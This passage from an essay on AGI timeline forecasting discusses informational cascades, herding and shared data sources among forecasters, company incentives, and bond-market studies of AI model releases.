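One forecaster can also count the same evidence twice. When AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the new points on the time horizon trend and also the reason Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he thought the Automated Coder (AC) required. Both changes could be right if using the model taught him something that METR's tasks had missed, but they aren't independent because both draw on the same model.

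### How copying builds agreement

When people copy one another, the group can end up with very little information, even if each person's decision to copy is sensible. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, worked out how this happens.

Suppose AGI will come either soon or late, and both seem equally likely at first. Each forecaster has one private piece of evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. They announce their verdicts in turn, each hearing the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them. Anyone who is undecided goes by their own evidence.

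| Forecaster | Own evidence points to | Has heard | Says |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Soon | Nothing | Soon |
| 2 | Soon | One "soon" | Soon |
| 3 | Late | Two "soon" | Soon |
| 4 | Late | Three "soon" | Soon |
| 5 | Late | Four "soon" | Soon |

Forecaster 3 can work out that the first two both had evidence for "soon". Those two pieces outweigh Forecaster 3's own evidence for "late", so Forecaster 3 says "soon" as well. Forecaster 4 realises that Forecaster 3 would have said "soon" whatever their own evidence was, learns nothing from it, and faces the same choice, as does everyone after that. Three of the five people in the table have evidence for "late", but all five say "soon".

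With these numbers, a long line of forecasters will settle on the wrong answer about 16% of the time. If 21 people shared their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than 3% of the time.

The cascade model fits some AGI forecasts better than others. A listener who hears a chief executive say "two to three years" can't tell how much of that forecast is based on unreleased models and how much on what other chief executives say. AI Futures Project publishes its probabilities, inputs and reasons, so readers can see which evidence it used. Cascades are fragile because people who understand the situation know how little evidence started them, so a single good public measurement can end a cascade. METR's report was an unusually detailed measurement, despite the redactions.

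Real people also influence one another in less calculated ways. For *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them to estimate facts about Switzerland, such as crime figures. The students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Depending on the question, they saw the group's average between rounds, every answer, or nothing about the others' answers. When they had information about the others' answers, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's average did not become much more accurate.

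Farrell (2011) replied in *Social Influence Benefits the Wisdom of Individuals in the Crowd* that the typical individual's estimate had improved, even if the group's hadn't. In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) reported a larger online experiment with groups of 40. The average estimate improved when everybody had the same number of contacts, because people whose first guesses were accurate changed them less and drew the others towards the truth. When one person was connected to everyone else, the group moved towards that person's guess, whether or not it was accurate.

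AGI forecasting probably looks more like the second arrangement, because so many people follow METR and a few prolific writers. Unlike a quiz, it also has no known answers, so nobody can check whether the people who stick to their forecasts are the accurate ones. But social influence doesn't always produce agreement. Sarma and colleagues point out that the superforecasters and experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) 2022 tournament still disagreed substantially about AI risks after months of organised discussion.

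### Who relies on whom?

The review warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors correlate. Kokotajlo says he has partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, and Lifland thinks that people who forecast earlier dates influenced him.

Some of the same people also appear in forecasts, reviews and data sources that look separate from the outside.

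| Person or organisation | Roles |
|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra | Built the influential 2020 compute model; works at METR; publishes forecasts; gave feedback on RAND's review |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Founded the AI Futures Project; appears on FutureSearch's chart; gave feedback on RAND's review |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Publishes forecasts; introduced the TED-AI milestone that the AI Futures Project uses; has influenced Kokotajlo's estimates |
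| Benjamin Todd | Wrote the 80,000 Hours review of expert forecasts, which RAND's review cites; forecasts on FRI's panel; appears on FutureSearch's chart |
| FutureSearch | Charts other people's forecasts; helped to write the timelines forecast for *AI 2027* |

None of this is improper, and giving feedback on a review doesn't mean writing it. The RAND review also thanks Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who expects AI to transform the economy slowly. But the early dates in the RAND review, the FutureSearch chart, the 80,000 Hours review and the AI Futures Project's updates don't come from four unconnected groups.

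Forecasters' data come from even fewer places. AI Futures Project calls METR's time horizons the best single piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation, despite their flaws. Greenblatt, Cotra and Wiblin have all cited them when explaining why they changed their minds, and in November several forecasters changed their forecasts in the same week because of one METR report. Many of the figures on computing power and benchmark scores come from Epoch AI. If METR has overestimated how fast time horizons are growing, much of the case for early dates contains the same mistake.

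People with the same data can still disagree. Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil each co-wrote forecasting models at Epoch AI, and Erdil has argued that AGI is decades away. Such disagreement keeps the correlation among AI specialists' forecasts below 1, but a reader who hears only from specialists who predict early dates won't benefit from it.

Selection can produce agreement even among people who never talk to each other. Suppose 1,000 people guess independently when AGI will arrive, and 100 of them say 2030 or sooner. If those 100 find the subject urgent enough to work on and the other 900 choose different careers, nearly all the professionals will agree on an early date. Their agreement shows only that a tenth of the original group held that view. Lifland discounted early dates for this reason in 2021. Sarma and colleagues raise a milder version of this concern about surveys of AI researchers,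 since people who are optimistic about a field may be more likely to join it.

### Money, urgency and inside knowledge

Companies that invest the most in AI also tend to make the boldest claims about AGI. Sarma and colleagues call this circular, because the forecasts help justify the spending and the spending makes the forecasts look credible. A company might also invest simply to keep a rival from building AGI first. Sarma and colleagues add that traders with stakes in AI companies could manipulate thinly traded prediction markets. Charities that ask donors to help prepare for AGI also have some incentive to predict early dates, while a researcher raising money for an alternative to language models has an incentive to predict late ones.

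Forecasts that attract money may even help bring about what they predict. Gordon Moore said that his law about progress in computer chips had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the predicted pace. If early AGI forecasts bring in enough funding and talent, AGI could arrive early partly because people predicted it. The forecasters would then be right, though their agreement might have been weak evidence when they published their forecasts.

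Demis Hassabis has acknowledged choosing some of his language to create urgency, and in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) he calls some of his terms "a little bit provocative". He had ended Google's developer conference by saying that humanity was in "the foothills of the singularity". In Semafor's *Google exec Demis Hassabis predicts we're at the foothills of the singularity*, he says that he and his colleagues had debated the line, and that he wanted to be "authentic about what I'm thinking with AGI". Both explanations can be true, since people often pick striking words for things they believe. He was explaining his choice of words, and neither account suggests that he changed his forecast dates for effect.

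Journalists can make a forecaster's changes of view look steadier than they were. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), a Chinese report on Hassabis's October interview, says he long predicted AGI in five to ten years, then changed this to three to five early in 2026, and later to two to three. It omits that he had already said three to five years in January 2025, so his timeline appears to shorten steadily when it actually went back and forth.

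The main argument for trusting company insiders is that they know things other people don't. They use models months before the public can, and METR's examination of Anthropic's records supported much of what the company's staff had been saying about faster research. METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Understating it doesn't look like hype, although a company approaching one of its own safety thresholds has a reason to give a low figure.

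AI Futures Project argues that insiders' claims deserve at least a little weight. If nobody at the AI companies thought they could reach AC by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that it would happen by then. The fact that some researchers do expect it must therefore be some evidence that it will.

The argument is valid, but the evidence it provides may be very weak. These companies employ so many researchers that a few would probably expect AC by 2029 whether or not it was coming. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 99% chance of finding such researchers if AC will arrive by 2029 and a 90% chance if it won't. Finding them is then only 1.1 times as likely if AC is coming as if it isn't. Finding none would have been ten times as likely if AC wasn't coming as if it was. The share of researchers who expect AC by 2029 would be much more informative than the fact that a few do.

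### Checking for information

Forecasters who learn from evidence should behave differently from forecasters who follow one another or a popular story.

| Check | If they are learning from evidence | If they are following one another or a story |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers stated in advance | They move when the trigger occurs | They move without it, or change it afterwards |
| Different starting views | They move the same way but stay some distance apart | They end up at the same number |
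| Direction of movement | Dates move later as well as earlier | Dates only get earlier |
| Definitions | Dates move while the milestone stays fixed | Dates move because the milestone gets easier |
| Market prices | Investors with money at stake respond too | Only commentators respond |

Few forecasters have said beforehand what would change their minds. The best example of one who did is a Redwood Research writer, who said in April 2026 that a real fourfold productivity gain at Anthropic would make their timeline radically shorter. Cotra calculated that METR's November report implied a gain at least that large, and several forecasters in the same circle then revised their forecasts sharply. That counts in their favour, but it is only one case, and the fourfold figure depends on Cotra's assumptions.

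Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for reconsidering late dates: AI that can complete multi-week software projects by itself, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. The first almost immediately proved ambiguous. According to Greenblatt, AI could already complete much longer projects in early 2026 if it could easily test its own work. Yet in October OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on only 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether the trigger had occurred or was still far off. Checking the second trigger requires records that only AI companies have.

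Kokotajlo later lowered his time horizon requirement, which is the kind of change this check should catch. He disclosed and explained the change, but it still means the old requirement wasn't a firm test.

People who start from different views should usually still differ after seeing the same evidence. If a report is four times as likely to appear if SAR will arrive by the end of 2027 than if it won't, someone who starts at 25% should move to 57%, and someone who starts at 5% should move to 17%. If the person who started at 5% also moves to 57%, they must have found the report more convincing, learned something else or copied the other person.

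The AI Futures Project's forecasts roughly pass this check. Linear interpolation of their August forecasts puts the probability of AC by the end of 2027 at about 52% for Kokotajlo and 18% for Lifland, a factor of about 5 in odds. In November, the team's probabilities of TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%, a factor of about 3.4 in odds. The gap seems to have narrowed but not closed, though the comparison is loose because TED-AI is a harder milestone than AC and the November range covers the whole team.

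Outside the team, reactions varied more. Davidson accepted one part of the argument for an early date more readily than another, and Zvi barely changed his view. Karthik Tadepalli, a doubter who was convinced, may be the most informative case. The broad panels would make a better test, since most of their members don't belong to this circle. Their forecasts had shifted in the same direction before November, but by much less. FRI's panel last gave its AGI dates in the spring, so nobody can yet say how its members interpreted METR's report.

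Forecasters have moved their AGI dates both earlier and later, and AI Futures Project opened its April update by reminding readers that it had promised to do so. This counts against the idea that forecasters only ever move their dates earlier, but not against herding. The swings of 2025 and early 2026 could have come from forecasters reacting separately to the same news or from forecasters copying one another.

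Checking whether forecasters changed their definitions gives the clearest evidence that their forecasts reflect real information. AI Impacts and Metaculus kept their questions fixed while their medians became much earlier after 2022, so easier milestones can't explain the change. Hassabis hasn't obviously lowered his standard for AGI either. According to 程, he dismisses high scores on fixed tests as narrow optimisation and says that real AGI must be capable of original thought. In February 2026 he proposed his test about Einstein's discoveries, and his dates have moved earlier since then. Kokotajlo's case is less clear, because when he moved his forecast to 2030, in 2020, he changed what he was forecasting at the same time.

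### Do investors agree?

Bond traders lose money when they are wrong, and most of them aren't part of the AGI forecasting world. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected AGI soon, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. A simplified textbook formula includes both effects:

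real interest rate ≈ impatience + annual chance of extinction + γ × expected growth in consumption

Here γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 2 and expected growth rises from 2% to 5% a year, the interest rate rises by six percentage points. But 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low when the three economists wrote, so they concluded that either AGI was further off or the market was badly wrong. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

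Interest rates depend on many things besides AI, so their level at any one time is hard to interpret. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, instead measured how yields on US government bonds changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On average, yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

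To test whether this was chance, the researchers replaced the release dates with random dates from the same years, 5,000 times. After they corrected for testing many bonds at once, the result for 15 trading days either side of a release had a p-value of 0.04, which is fairly good evidence against chance. The p-value for 30 days either side was 0.13, which is weak evidence. A second test, which shifted the bond data in time, gave weaker results, with p-values of 0.08 for the 15-day window and 0.15 for the 30-day window.

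The falls came mainly around the 17 releases when the Metaculus median for strong AGI moved earlier, not around the 13 when it moved later. So traders with money at stake may have been responding to the same news as Metaculus's volunteer forecasters.

But yields fell, while the simple theory says they should rise when AGI seems closer. With γ at 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered either expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Extreme outcomes include extinction and a world so rich that money no longer matters. It would be strange for investors to think these outcomes less likely because AI had improved faster than expected.

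In other theories, yields can fall on good news about AI. The gains might go to wealthy people who save a lot and want safe assets, or a stronger economy might make government debt safer. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the risk-free interest rate still drops to nearly zero, while yields on bonds of every maturity fall only slightly. If AGI can push rates up or down, we can't infer from rates when investors expect it.

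*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) extended the first study's sample to 47 models, including 23 open-weight ones, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, leaving almost no effect overall. Metaculus dates moved similarly around both kinds. There was also no meaningful difference in yields between releases when the Metaculus date moved earlier and those when it moved later, which weakens the link that made the first study relevant to AGI dates.

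The size of the original effect is also puzzling. Björkegren calculates from an earlier version of the study that model releases in 2023 and 2024 would have lowered long-term yields by a total of 1.5 percentage points, when they averaged about 4.25%. Share prices aren't an easy alternative, because they rise whenever investors expect AI companies to make more money, with or without AGI.

Both bond studies end in 2025, before forecasters revised their forecasts in spring and November 2026. Repeating the test around METR's report would add only one date, and it would be almost impossible to separate the report's effect on yields from the effects of everything else that week.
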